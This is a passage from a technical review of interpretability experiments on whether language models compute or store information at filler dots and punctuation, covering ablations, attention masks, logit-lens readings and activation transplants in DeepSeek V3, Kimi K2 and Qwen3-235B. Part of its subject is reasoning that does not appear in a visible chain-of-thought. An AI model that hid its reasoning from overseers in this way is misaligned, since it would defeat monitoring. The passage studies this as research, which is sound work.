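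These careful controls make breakage or a structural role unlikely, but they do not show where the model first computed the sentiment. In a phrase such as "Don't doubt it", the model has to turn a negative word into a positive message. Tigges and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small the activity at the negated word usually changes sign between the first and tenth layers. A comma after the phrase could then hold a copy of the result, or it could receive "don't" and "doubt" separately and combine them. Ablating the comma would do the same damage in either case.

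In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models on logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" and tested the role of punctuation in two ways. In one test, they zeroed only the full stops and the question mark at a single layer, and called the punctuation necessary at that layer if accuracy collapsed. In the other, they zeroed everything except the punctuation, and called the punctuation sufficient if accuracy stayed high.

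Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of the 12 layers in GPT-2 small, one of the 24 in DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, and none in Gemma-2 2B. A result for one model is therefore poor evidence about another.

Neither necessity nor sufficiency shows where the information came from. By layer 7, GPT-2 may have finished reasoning at other words and gathered the results at the punctuation. The question mark is also the last token of the example puzzle. If the model gives its answer from that position, late-layer activity there will be both necessary and sufficient, whatever the earlier punctuation does.

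One result also casts doubt on the zeroing method. At layer 4, GPT-2 did well when every token except the question mark was zeroed, but badly when only the full stops were zeroed. Missing information alone cannot explain the failure, because the model succeeded with less information. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark.

Deleting tokens from the text is even cruder. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) removed minor words and punctuation from MMLU, a benchmark of academic questions, and BABILong-4k, a benchmark of facts scattered through long texts. On MMLU, Llama-3-8B scored 43.0% with the full text, 41.9% without punctuation and 36.5% without common function words. Even when the researchers had GPT-4o delete only what it judged safe to remove, accuracy fell for all four models on both benchmarks, by 1.6 to 6.1 points.

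The deletions may have removed places where the models store context. They also removed positions where the models could compute, and left ungrammatical text of a kind rare in training data. Some of the deleted words may have mattered to the meaning after all.

A second experiment in the paper favours storage. The researchers trained a copy of each model to reconstruct the preceding text from the activity at one token. Reconstruction worked best from punctuation and words such as "the", and worst from nouns. A single linear map also tended to approximate the changes between layers better for tokens that allowed better reconstruction. This fits storage, because a position that mainly holds copies would need little non-linear processing. But the correlation between reconstruction quality and linearity was only 0.05 in Llama-3-8B and at most 0.56 in any model. The model also may not use everything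 that the reconstruction recovers.

### Preparing for later tokens

A model doesn't need arithmetic to predict the next dot in a row of dots. If it adds 74 and 6 at a dot, it seems to be doing work that is useful only for predicting a later token. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked whether models learn to do this, which they call pre-caching. The alternative, which they call breadcrumbs, is that a model computes only the features that help with the current prediction, and those features happen to be useful at later positions too.

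Their test changes how the model learns. Let ℓⱼ be the model's prediction error at position j. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of these errors. The activity at position i affects ℓᵢ and every later error ℓⱼ, since later positions read from i. Training therefore encourages the model to prepare something at position i that is useful at position j. The researchers removed this encouragement by ignoring the effect of earlier activity on later errors, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read earlier positions, but its training doesn't encourage it to prepare anything there for later use. If it performs much worse than an ordinary model, pre-caching must matter.

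The first experiment used a task that requires preparation. Each position n receives a random number xₙ. The required output is usually xₙ itself, but with probability p it is sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀). A two-layer transformer can do this easily if every position computes its own sine in the first layer, because a later position then only has to add ten of them. Without that preparation, one MLP has to compute ten sines at once.

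The ordinary models learned the task, with normalised errors between 0.003 and 0.096. The myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. The ordinary models prepared the sines even when p was 0.01 and about 90% of them were never used.

This experiment also clearly shows computation at a position. After the first layer, a linear readout could recover sin(10xₙ) at position n, but not the sines of earlier numbers. The readout could not have computed the sine from xₙ, because the two have almost no linear correlation. Attention cannot have copied the sine from another position, because it was absent from the input and first appeared at position n. The later sum depends on this value. Few experiments on large models are nearly this clear, because a number such as 74 can appear at several positions at nearly the same layer.

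The result was different on ordinary text, where a GPT-2-sized model reached an error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could not read earlier positions reached 5.33. Myopic training therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size among Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, so pre-caching may matter more in larger models. But the researchers only fine-tuned those models, which had already had ordinary training.

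They also tested something close to filler by training models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, written backwards and padded with zeros to a length of five or ten. The extra zeros come after the digits, so the last ones can attend to both numbers. On problems with two five-digit numbers, the longer padding improved the ordinary model's accuracy to 99%, while the myopic model's fell from 39% to 5%.

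Wu and colleagues conclude that pre-caching is probably responsible for the useful work at the zeros, but the model may not have multiplied there. Myopic training removes the incentive to compute at a zero and the incentive to copy digits there for later. Either loss could explain the gap. Wu and colleagues also say that longer inputs make it harder for attention to find the right tokens, which alone could explain why the myopic model got worse.

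DeepSeek V3 and similar models had no special training with filler, so a breadcrumbs explanation is possible for any sum found at their dots. After a question, the next token could be the answer, so a model may work towards 80 at every dot as part of ordinary next-token prediction. The answer position may then use that work or compute the answer separately. Finding 80 at a dot does not show which happened.

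### Cutting the routes into and out of the filler

If an experimenter has shown, with the controls described so far, that ablating ten dots after the tungsten question specifically damages the answer, the dots could still be doing computation or storing information, or perhaps playing a structural role that the earlier controls missed. The following tests address where the model forms 80. Finding where it looks up 74 or 6 requires repeating them for those numbers.

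The first test uses a mask to stop the dots from attending to the question, or to any words in between that could pass on its contents. The dots' benefit should disappear if they hold anything about tungsten and carbon, and remain if they only play a structural role. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* used this kind of mask and, as described earlier, found that the uplift on zero-shot multiplication survived. The paper suggests that shifts in attention or position could explain this, though its masks did not reveal one mechanism that held across tasks and kinds of filler.

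A mask that starts partway up the model can separate computation from storage, but a complete mask cannot, because both need information from the question. Suppose that 74 and 6 have both reached the dots by layer 30 of a 60-layer model, and that no position in the question yet holds 80. The experimenter blocks the dots from reading the question from layer 31 onwards. If the model forms 80 at the end of the question in layer 35, the dots cannot copy it. If 80 still appears at a dot and affects the answer, the model formed it in the dots.

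The weak point of this test is the claim that no question position holds 80 at layer 30, because the logit lens may miss a number in a form it cannot decode, especially in early layers. Trying several cut-off layers helps. If the dots copy a finished sum, the benefit should return only when they have access to the question after the sum has formed there. If they compute the sum, the benefit should return as soon as they can collect both addends.

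The second test blocks the answer position from attending to the dots, in one or a few layers at a time, to show at which layers it receives the information it uses. Mamidanna and colleagues ran an equivalent test on sums without filler. In the intact Llama-3-8B, they stopped the last position from attending to anything except the first token and itself, in one layer at a time. Doing this in layer 15 damaged performance on every task they tried, and in layer 16 on all but two.

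They then looked at what the last position read in those two layers, the only ones where the restricted model let it read other positions. The model still had 95.5% accuracy on A + B + C after the researchers removed 59 of the 64 attention heads in these layers. Three of the remaining five attended mainly to the first, second and third number respectively. The logit lens did not show the correct answer clearly until about layer 24. In the restricted model, then, the last position collected the numbers separately and added them several layers later. The intact model had very similar attention patterns and logit lens readings, so it is less likely that the restriction forced the model into an unusual method.

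The same comparison could work for filler. If the dots hold only 74 and 6, the answer position should read them early, and 80 should first appear at the answer position some layers later. If the dots form 80, the answer position should read them after 80 has appeared at the dots. But the read should also come late if the dots only store a finished 80. The test can therefore show that the answer position does the addition, but a late read doesn't show whether the dots computed the sum or copied it.

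Cutting one layer can also have little effect if the answer position gets the same information at another layer. And the pattern in Llama may be specific to bare arithmetic. The restricted model solved every problem of the form "The sum of A and B is" that the intact model solved, but only 0.5% of the word problems about John's and Jane's cookies that the intact model solved. A question that needs two facts about elements could be more like the word problem than the bare sum.

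### Finding where a value first affects the answer

A third approach traces a piece of information across layers and positions. The experimenter inserts activations from a donor prompt at one layer and position at a time, looking for the earliest place where the donor's value changes the answer. If the value first affects the answer at the question and only later at the dots, it was probably copied there. If it never has an effect at the question, the dots are a better candidate for where it was computed.

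Chauhan and colleagues replaced a model's activity at either the first sentence of a puzzle or the full stop after it with activity from another puzzle, at each layer in turn. In the early layers of GPT-2, replacing the sentence's activity often made the model answer according to the other puzzle. This effect dropped sharply around layer 4, where replacing the full stop's activity had its largest effect. In DeepSeek-Coder, the effect of replacing the full stop's activity rose from about 20% of cases to 60% at layer 4 and then fell back. This order fits a transfer of information from the sentence to the full stop, but not perfectly, because Chauhan and colleagues expected the full stop to keep its effect after the transfer.

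Arithmetic is harder to test because transplanting the addends also changes the sum. A donor with the same sum, such as hafnium plus oxygen, does not fully solve this, because if the answer stays at 80 after the transplant, the dots may have passed on either the sum or the addends, 72 and 8.

Changing the operation gives a clearer result. Suppose the target problem is lead minus neon, 82 − 10 = 72, and the experimenter inserts the dots from tungsten plus carbon, 74 + 6 = 80. If the model answers 68, the dots carried 74 and 6, and the model subtracted them elsewhere. An answer of 80 is less conclusive than 68, because the dots may have carried either the finished sum or the two numbers with the instruction to add them. The experimenter could also transplant a few layers at a time. A change from 68 in earlier layers to 80 in later ones would suggest when the sum forms.

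Even then, the experimenter has to run the same test at the end of the question. If an 80 at the dots affects the answer at layer 40, but the same 80 at the end of the question already affected it at layer 35, the 80 at the dots is not new. It is hard to tell which came first when the layers are close together or when the model spreads a value over several positions that each have little effect alone.

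### Freezing the MLPs at the dots

The most direct difference between storage and computation at a dot is that attention alone can bring in a copy, while combining 74 and 6 into a usable 80 usually requires the MLPs as well. The experimenter can therefore let attention deliver its information as usual but replace each MLP's output at the dots with its average over many questions at the same dot and layer.

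If the dots only store copies, the model should still answer 80. It should also answer 80 if the dots play a structural role, because the average preserves whatever is the same for every question. If the model adds at the dots, the sum should no longer form there. The test therefore complements blocking the question, which separates a structural role from the other two possibilities but can't distinguish storing copies from adding.

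Freezing the MLPs in every layer would also stop the dots from looking up an atomic number, so a wrong answer would not show that the addition happens there. To test the addition alone, the experimenter should freeze them only in the layers after both numbers have reached the dots. Freezing the MLPs may also change the attention weights, because a dot's later queries depend on earlier MLP outputs. Holding the weights at their values from the intact run, as Tigges and colleagues did in their experiment with commas, prevents the dots from losing their copies for this reason.

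Neither result would be conclusive alone. A correct answer under the freeze would not completely rule out addition at the dots, because attention can average two numbers, which may be enough to represent their sum. A wrong answer could mean that the MLPs were needed to turn a copy into a form that later layers can use. One control is a question that requires only one fact, such as the atomic number of tungsten. If the dots store that number too, and the model still answers correctly under the same freeze, the freeze has probably not damaged storage in general.

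### The recombination test

Transplanting only one of the two addends can produce a sum that neither prompt contained. The target is again tungsten plus carbon, 74 + 6 = 80, and the donor is silver plus oxygen, 47 + 8 = 55. The experimenter replaces only the representation of the first addend, so the model has 47 from the donor and 6 from the target, which add up to 53.

Suppose first that the experimenter makes the replacement at the word "tungsten", and that 53 then appears at the dots. The original target run contained 74, 6 and 80, and the donor run contained 47, 8 and 55. Neither contained 53, so the model must have computed it after the patched site. But the model could have added 47 and 6 at the end of the question, which also comes after "tungsten", and then copied 53 to the dots.

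A further ablation blocks attention from the filler dots to the question after both addends have reached the dots, but before the sum, 53, appears in the activations at any question token. If 53 still forms at a dot, the model did the addition in the filler.

The experimenter can get the same assurance by moving the replacement into the filler. Suppose the first few dots hold 74 and later ones hold 6. The experimenter replaces the cache entries of the first few dots with the donor's, which hold 47, and leaves the question alone. The question's columns come before the dots, so the causal mask prevents them from receiving the 47. If a later dot then holds 53, the sum must have formed in the filler. The experimenter should also block the later dots and the answer position from reading the word "tungsten" or anything after it that holds 74 or 80, since the original number would otherwise compete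 with the new one. The later dots still need a source for the 6, so the test works only if they already hold it or can read it from "carbon" without also receiving the old sum.

Finding 53 at a dot does not show that the answer depends on it. The model may have collected 47 and 6 at the answer position and added them there, leaving the dot's 53 unused. So the experimenter should also freeze the MLPs at the later dots, starting after the two addends have arrived. The model should then stop answering 53 if it formed the useful 53 at those dots, but continue if it did the addition at the answer position. The table shows how to interpret the possible answers when the replacement is in the filler.

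| Answer | Where 53 appears | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 53, until the later dots' MLPs are frozen | At a later dot, before the last layer | The model added 47 and 6 in the filler. |
| 53, even with those MLPs frozen | At the answer position | The dots stored the addends, and the answer position added them. |
| 80 | Nowhere | The model did not use the patched copy, or had already formed the sum. |
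| 55 | Nowhere | The transplant carried the donor's sum or both of its addends. |
| 82 | Nowhere | The transplant carried the donor's 8 and not its 47. |

Published transplants come close to this design. Brauer and colleagues replaced only the dots where one addend was readable, but they used pairs of questions that shared the other addend. If the donor question is silver plus carbon, for instance, its answer is 53, so a model that gives 53 after the transplant might have added the new 47 to 6, or it might have received a 53 that formed elsewhere in the donor run. Using a donor question in which both elements differ removes that ambiguity.

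The possible answers should be further apart than 53 and 55. When Brauer and colleagues' decoding method got a number wrong, it often returned one that was off by one, or another quantity from the same calculation. Silver plus calcium (47 + 20 = 67) would be a better donor, because the four main outcomes would then be 53, 67, 80 and 94. The experimenter also needs to measure how often the model answers 53 by accident, using transplants from prompts with other first elements, each of which should produce a different sum.

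The main difficulty is replacing one addend without disturbing the other. A dot may hold both, so swapping its whole activation would also bring in the donor's 8. An experimenter could instead change only a direction that represents the first number, as Tigges and colleagues did with the sentiment direction. But a direction found by optimisation may push the activity outside its normal range. The work may also be spread across the dots, with no separate site for 74. Failure to produce 53 is therefore weak evidence against computation, though a reliable 53 that passes the further cuts is strong evidence for it.

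The table compares the predictions for where the model forms 80. "Published" means researchers have used the test or a close equivalent. "Reasoned" means the prediction follows from how transformers work, but no published experiment is cited here to support it.

| Test | 80 forms at the dots | Dots store copies | Structural role | Status | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the dots with a matched replacement | Answer fails | Answer fails | Answer survives | Published for punctuation by Tigges and colleagues | Cannot separate computation from storage |
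| Block the dots from reading the question in every layer | Benefit disappears | Benefit disappears | Benefit remains | Published for filler | Other words may pass the question's contents on |
| Block them only after 74 and 6 arrive | 80 still forms at a dot | A later copy of 80 cannot arrive; copies of 74 and 6 remain | No effect | Reasoned | The question may already hold 80 in an unreadable form |
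| Block the answer position from the dots, layer by layer | Late reads matter | Early reads matter for addends, late reads for a copied sum | No question-specific pattern | Published for sums without filler by Mamidanna and colleagues | The model may read the same information in several layers |
| Find where 80 first affects the answer | First at a dot | First at the question, or at the answer position if the dots hold only addends | Never from a dot | Published for full stops by Chauhan and colleagues; reasoned for sums | Transplanted addends can look like a transplanted sum |
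| Freeze the dots' MLPs after 74 and 6 arrive | Answer fails | Answer survives | Answer survives | Reasoned | Copies may need MLPs, and attention may be able to add |
| Replace one addend in the filler, then freeze the later dots' MLPs | 53 before the freeze, but not after | 53 before and after if the dots hold addends; 80 if they hold only the sum | 80 throughout | Reasoned; Brauer and colleagues published a simpler transplant | The two addends may not have separate sites |

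## Ablations of filler tokens in three large open models

In July 2026, two papers used several of these tests on large models that had no special training with filler. Brauer and colleagues studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda studied Qwen3-235B in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. Both papers followed up on the uplift Greenblatt described in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. All three models have public weights, so experimenters can read and replace their internal activity.

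### Attention moves from the question to the filler

Brauer and colleagues first measured what the answer position attends to on questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. With or without filler, 70–90% of its attention went to the system prompt and the solved examples. Without filler, its attention to the question peaked at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler, only 3–4% went to the question in that layer, while 13% went to the filler when there were ten dots and 18% when there were a hundred. In the middle layers, 5–12% of the filler positions' attention went to the question. In layer 40, 19–23% of the attention from late filler positions went to earlier filler positions. Brauer and colleagues call this a relay from question to filler to answer.

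Some of the fall in the question's share is unavoidable, because attention weights add up to one. But if the 13% that went to the ten dots had come evenly from everything else, the question's share would have fallen only to about 13.7%, so it seems that the dots reduced attention to the question in particular.

Attention weights do not show what information moved, or whether the answer depended on it. These weights are also averages over many heads, and Brauer and colleagues did not test the effect of blocking the connections. The pattern may not be general. In models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, Jang and colleagues found that filler often continued the attention pattern of the original prompt and only sometimes focused on the question or the answer options.

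### Reading numbers with the logit lens

To predict a token, a model takes the final layer's vector h at the current position, normalises it and multiplies it by a matrix W, called the unembedding. The result, W·norm(h), is a list of scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same two steps to a vector from a lower layer. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a post about GPT-2. It can work because each layer adds to a running vector, so the middle layers may already represent a token in roughly the same form as the final layer.

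The logit lens often gives no interpretable reading, especially in early layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave none before layer 21, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023). The tuned lens introduced in that paper learns a correction for each layer, and it gave interpretable readings in those earlier layers. Brauer and colleagues chose not to use it because its training pulls every reading towards the model's final output, and they were looking for intermediate values. Instead, they compared the logit lens with a Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change at one layer would affect a late layer. For each number, the two lenses had the same best layer and position, and their accuracies were within two points of each other.

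The table shows those best readings for DeepSeek V3 on 244 correctly answered two-element questions with ten dots. The percentage is how often the right value scored higher than every other whole number.

| Value | Best place to read it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First atomic number | The label "Filler:", layer 50 | 78.7% |
| Second atomic number | A dot, layer 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | The answer position, layer 59 | 88.5% |

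Only one of the three values is easiest to read at a dot. The label "Filler:" comes after the question and before the dots, so the model can already attend to both elements there. The sum is easiest to read at the answer position, near the top of a model with about sixty layers, where the reading is nearly the same as the model's output. These readings are at least as consistent with the model keeping the two numbers in the filler region and adding them at the answer position as with it adding them at the dots.

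When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, both atomic numbers were still readable, but the correct sum was almost absent. After Brauer and colleagues combined readings from across the filler, the sum was among the top two numbers on 21.7% of correctly answered questions and 2.0% of incorrectly answered ones. They conclude that the model looked up both facts but failed to add them. That is plausible, but the right number will not appear in the last layers of a model that is about to give a wrong one, whatever went wrong earlier. It would help to know whether the wrong answer appeared in the filler instead.

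The combined readings come from a decoding method that doesn't need to know the true values. It takes each token's probability at every filler position and every layer from 30 upwards, subtracts the average over all questions, and adds up the results. The two highest-scoring numbers were the two atomic numbers on 35% of the questions DeepSeek V3 answered correctly and 74% of those Kimi K2 did. When a Claude Sonnet model saw the top 50 tokens, including words, it named both numbers in 82% and 90% of cases, respectively. It still named both in 39% and 28% of cases after the researchers replaced the true numbers with random ones, presumably because the list also contained the names of elements. The higher figures therefore partly reflect Sonnet's knowledge of chemistry. The method recovered almost nothing when the researchers gave Sonnet another question's list, so the filler region contains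 information about the particular question.

### Transplants between questions

The readings cannot show that the model uses these numbers, so Brauer and colleagues also ran transplants in DeepSeek V3. They took 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. For each pair, they copied the KV cache at the filler positions, in every layer, from one question (the donor) to the other. They then checked the rank of the donor's answer among the model's possible next tokens, where rank 1 is the most likely.

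With a hundred dots, the donor's answer moved from rank 96 (95% interval 81 to 108) to rank 11 (8 to 13). In 13% of pairs (11% to 16%), it reached rank 1 and the model gave the donor's answer, which the paper calls a full swap. The rate of full swaps was 22% (15% to 32%) among pairs where the model had answered the donor question correctly and the target question incorrectly. The effect also appeared with counting filler and with as few as ten tokens, and it grew with more filler.

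The equations task, which requires no remembered facts, gave a similar result. In each of the 409 pairs, the two problems had the same arithmetic in the final question but different values of y, the variable it asked about. The donor's answer moved from rank 236 (201 to 283) to rank 15 (12 to 20). The model changed its answer in 34.7% of pairs (30.3% to 39.4%) and switched to the donor's answer in 6.4% (4.2% to 8.8%).

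These results are strong evidence that question-specific content in the filler region affects the answer. The donor and target had the same layout and filler, so a structural role that is identical for every question cannot explain the results. General damage cannot explain them either, because it would not favour the donor's answer over the other numbers the model might give.

The rank makes the effect look larger than it was, though, because a token at rank 11 may still have a tiny probability. On the equations task, about four in five changed answers matched neither the original answer nor the donor's. The question remains in the prompt during a transplant, so the answer position may have received two conflicting values of y and produced a mixture. The replaced activity may also have disturbed the model in a less specific way. Transplants from donors with the same y but different irrelevant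 variables would show how often the answer changes when the values of y don't conflict.

### Which filler positions matter

In another experiment, Brauer and colleagues used two-element questions with fifty dots. They marked the positions where the logit lens read the first atomic number correctly on more than 15% of questions in at least one layer. They then transplanted only those positions, using pairs of questions with different first elements and the same second element. They did the same for the second number. The table shows how many places the donor's answer rose from a starting rank of about 90, with 95% intervals in brackets.

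| Number that differs | Positions replaced | Places gained | Full swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (405 pairs) | All 53 | 70 (61–85) | 7.4% |
| First | 12 where it is readable | 65 (54–76) | 4.4% |
| First | The other 41 | 12 (9–16) | 0.0% |
| Second (436 pairs) | All 53 | 58 (44–73) | 2.8% |
| Second | 16 where it is readable | 49 (38–63) | 1.1% |
| Second | The other 37 | 12 (9–16) | 0.2% |

Transplanting activity at twelve positions produced 93% of the full effect for the first number, while transplanting it at the other 41 did little. The researchers had used the logit lens to predict which positions would matter before they transplanted anything, so its readings were not just a by-product. The small effect at the other 41 is weaker evidence about what damaging those positions would do, because the two questions shared an element and the donor's activity at many of those positions was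 probably almost the same as the activity it replaced.

The table also hints that the filler probably supplied the two numbers and the answer position added them. If the answer position had mainly read a finished sum from the end of the filler, replacing those last positions should have had a large effect. They should be among the other 41 and the other 37 positions, unless an atomic number was readable there too. The dots may not have supplied both numbers by themselves, because fifty dots make 53 positions, and the extra ones may include the label where the first number was easiest to read.

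### What the transplants leave open

A transplant cannot show whether a value was computed at the filler or copied from an earlier token, and in both of these tasks the model could have computed the value before the filler. DeepSeek V3 can recall tungsten's atomic number, 74, at the word "tungsten". In the equations task, a line such as "cad = 2bec − 21" follows the line that gives bec as 50, so the model can work out that cad is 79 at the end of that line.

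The readings from the equations task leave it unclear whether the model calculated y during the filler or before it. In the combined readings from the filler, y was among the top two numbers on 82% of questions, but the number it was calculated from was there on only 2%. That would make sense if the model had calculated y earlier and copied only the result. But without filler, the whole chain appeared at the answer position, with earlier steps in lower layers, and a model that already had y would not need to repeat those steps. The combined readings might also miss the starting number because they leave out the first thirty layers. Readings and transplants at the lines that define the variables could help settle this.

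The two-element transplants also don't show that what the model does at the filler positions raises its accuracy. They used only questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly with filler. Dots raise its accuracy on this type of question by only three points, so many of the pairs probably contain questions it could have answered without filler. On those questions, the model may have moved work or storage to the filler without gaining anything from it.

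All the transplants were done on DeepSeek V3, and the evidence from inside Kimi K2 comes only from readings. Both models ran with most of their weights compressed to about four bits. When Brauer and colleagues repeated the two-element readings on DeepSeek at its normal precision, the best position for the second number moved by four places and little else changed.

### Patching one kind of filler into another

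Baherwani and colleagues studied why some filler works better than other filler. They gave Qwen3-235B short pieces of code and asked it how many variables were assigned a value. With ten solved examples in the prompt, a hundred tokens of animal names raised accuracy a good deal, while the same number of tokens of Fibonacci numbers raised it only slightly.

The order of the filler mattered. Baherwani and colleagues found that fifty tokens of animal names followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers gave most of the benefit of animal names alone, but the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. They infer that early filler positions matter most. Another possibility is that the opening tokens affect how the model treats everything after them.

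They then copied the residual stream at all the filler positions from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers, at various layers. Recovery is the share of the accuracy gap between the two fillers that this copying closed, so 0 means no improvement over Fibonacci numbers and 1 means accuracy as good as with animal names.

| Patched layer | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
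| 20 | 1.11 |
| 30 | 1.14 |
| 40 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 60 | 0.40 |
| 70 | −0.13 |
| 80 | −0.07 |
| 90 | −0.06 |

The recovery of 0.95 at layer 0 was almost guaranteed. At that layer, the residual stream at each position contains only the token's vector, so swapping the vectors across the whole span is the same as typing animal names in place of Fibonacci numbers. The model then processes the animal names as it normally would. Recovery would be close to 1 whether the filler positions computed, stored information or only affected the format.

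The decline after layer 30 suggests that later positions read most of what they need from the filler between layers 30 and 70. A patch at layer 50 leaves the Fibonacci activity in place below that layer, so later positions can read the animal activity only from layer 50 upwards. This patch gave about half the benefit, and patches from layer 70 upwards gave none. The paper gives no margins of error for the negative values, so they may be noise around zero.

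Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises in early layers. The patches don't establish this, because a patch at layer 0 lets the model compute whatever it needs in later layers, while a patch at layer 30 includes everything computed up to that point. Patching one position had no effect, which they take as evidence that the computation is spread across positions. It could also mean that many positions held the same information, since the other 99 or so kept their Fibonacci activity.

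The patch can show that something about animal names helps. But both runs in each comparison also used the same piece of code, so the patch can't show whether the help comes from information about the code or from a general effect of the filler on the model.

### What the probes add

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. Baherwani and colleagues averaged the residual stream over all the filler positions and trained probes on it to predict the correct count, which a random guess would get right 20% of the time. At layer 0, the probes scored exactly 20%, as expected, because the filler tokens are the same for every question. The patch at that layer, which closed 95% of the gap, therefore carried no information about the code.

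From layer 15 upwards, the probes did better with animal names than with Fibonacci numbers, scoring 70.0% and 54.7% respectively at layer 75. Every score in the paper's results is a multiple of 1/150, which suggests that the test set had 150 questions. Each score would then have a margin of error of about eight points either way. The fifteen-point difference is probably real, but smaller differences between layers mean little.

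The probes scored between 41% and 57% from layer 15 upwards even in prompts without filler. Those prompts have no filler positions to average over, so the scores must come from some other part of the prompt and are not directly comparable with the scores from filler. They still show that a fair amount of information about the count is available without filler. The animal filler may hold a clearer copy of that information, or the model may work out more of the count there. Probing can't distinguish between these explanations, and the probes may also detect features that only correlate with a high count, such as the length of the code.

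### When the filler cannot read the question

Baherwani and colleagues switched to four-digit multiplication for the masking experiments. With a zero-shot prompt, Qwen3-235B scored 57.3% without filler and 60.9% with counting filler. The model still scored 60.7% when they stopped the filler from attending to anything before it.

The filler was the same for every problem, so with this mask in place its activations were also the same for every problem. Any gain that remains must come from the filler's structural role.

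The gain of 3.6 points is small for a test with 1,000 problems. If the two conditions had used different problems, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.3 points either way. They used the same problems, which normally reduces the margin. The gain would be statistically significant if fewer than about 340 answers in total switched between right and wrong, but the paper doesn't report how many did. The difference of 0.2 points between the masked and unmasked scores is also too imprecise to rule out that the mask removed the whole gain.

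Log-probabilities give better support. The average log-probability of the correct answer rose by 0.630 with unmasked filler and 0.641 with masked filler. If these are natural logarithms, its typical probability nearly doubled in both cases.

A second set of masks blocked one part of the prompt at a time. The table puts its zero-shot results below the first one.

| What the filler could not read | No filler | Filler, unmasked | Filler, masked |
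|---|---|---|---|
| Anything before it (first set) | 57.3% | 60.9% | 60.7% |
| Anything before it (second set) | 41.8% | 47.2% | 48.8% |
| The question | 42.1% | 50.4% | 49.5% |
| Other filler positions | 42.0% | 50.8% | 48.1% |
| The system prompt | 40.2% | 48.7% | 47.9% |

The baselines in the second set are about 15 points lower than the 57.3% in the first. That difference is too large to be sampling error, so something in the set-up must have changed, but the paper doesn't explain what. Within the second set, the four unmasked scores should measure the same thing, but they range from 47.2% to 50.8%, a spread of 3.6 points, which is as large as the gain in the first row.

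Still, the gain persisted in both sets and was larger in the second. This is fairly good evidence that filler can help this model on this prompt without access to the question, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The differences between the individual masks are too small to show which connections matter. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler positions build on one another, since blocking attention between them lowered the score by 2.7 points, but that difference is within the noise.

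The ten-shot results are weaker still. In the first set, accuracy was 69.8% with pi digits as filler and 67.9% with counting, against 70.3% without filler, so a mask had no gain to remove. In the second set, which used random numbers as filler, Baherwani and colleagues report a drop of 1.9 points from hiding the system prompt and 1.5 from hiding the solved examples, yet they say that hiding the examples caused the largest drop. Hiding the system prompt, the examples and the question together raised accuracy by 2.0 points.

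Another experiment in the paper gives a clearer case of a structural role. The researchers trained Qwen3-235B to reason about two questions in turn, with a penalty if its reasoning about the first contained anything relevant to the second. Its accuracy on the second question was 96.5%. Deleting the reasoning about the first reduced this to 94.4%, but replacing that reasoning with a single random token restored the full accuracy. The model needed some text in that place, but not any particular text, so the drop is not evidence that it had hidden useful work there.

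### Whether the two papers conflict

One paper finds that the filler contains information about the question that affects the answer, while the other finds a gain that doesn't depend on such information. Their experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Brauer and colleagues | Baherwani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model for interventions | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen3-235B |
| Tasks | Remembered facts, equations | Counting variables (patches, probes), multiplication (masks) |
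| Solved examples in the prompt | Five | Ten for patches and probes; none or ten for masks |
| What differs between donor and target | The question | The kind of filler |
| Filler blocked from the question | No | Yes, on multiplication only |

These results don't contradict each other, because Qwen3-235B may benefit from filler for structural reasons on zero-shot multiplication while DeepSeek V3 uses it to hold facts. A single model could also do both on the same question, reading a stored number from the filler but gaining accuracy for another reason. Brauer and colleagues did not test which part of DeepSeek V3's uplift depends on the content they transplanted. Filler before the question didn't help DeepSeek V3, which counts against some structural explanations but not all.

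Even the results for Qwen3-235B do not support a single account. The patching and probing experiments used a task on which animal names help a lot, while the masking experiments used a different task with different filler. Nobody has shown that the gain from animal names would remain with the mask applied.

### Follow-ups

No one seems to have independently replicated either set of internal experiments, but two later papers are relevant to interpreting them. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) studies how models repeat a name from earlier in a text. When the researchers masked attention from the surrounding words to the name, the model often produced a different name for the same thing. Restoring that attention in one group of layers at a time suggested that the surrounding words store information needed for an exact copy. The "Filler:" label and the dots could store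 information in the same way. In some prompts, this mask also reduced how much later positions attended to the name, even though it left those connections open. A mask between question and filler could have similar side effects on the answer position.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studies Baherwani's question in models trained by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning. The researchers replaced the reasoning for one question with reasoning of similar length for another, and measured how likely the model was to give its original answer. The probability fell on average in every model, so they concluded that none was doing invisible reasoning. The result rules out a model that ignores the words and uses them only as extra positions. But the swap would also lower the probability in a model that used both the words and some hidden computation. Reasoning about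 the wrong question may also mislead the model, as wrong information can in any transplant.

### Experiments that would settle more

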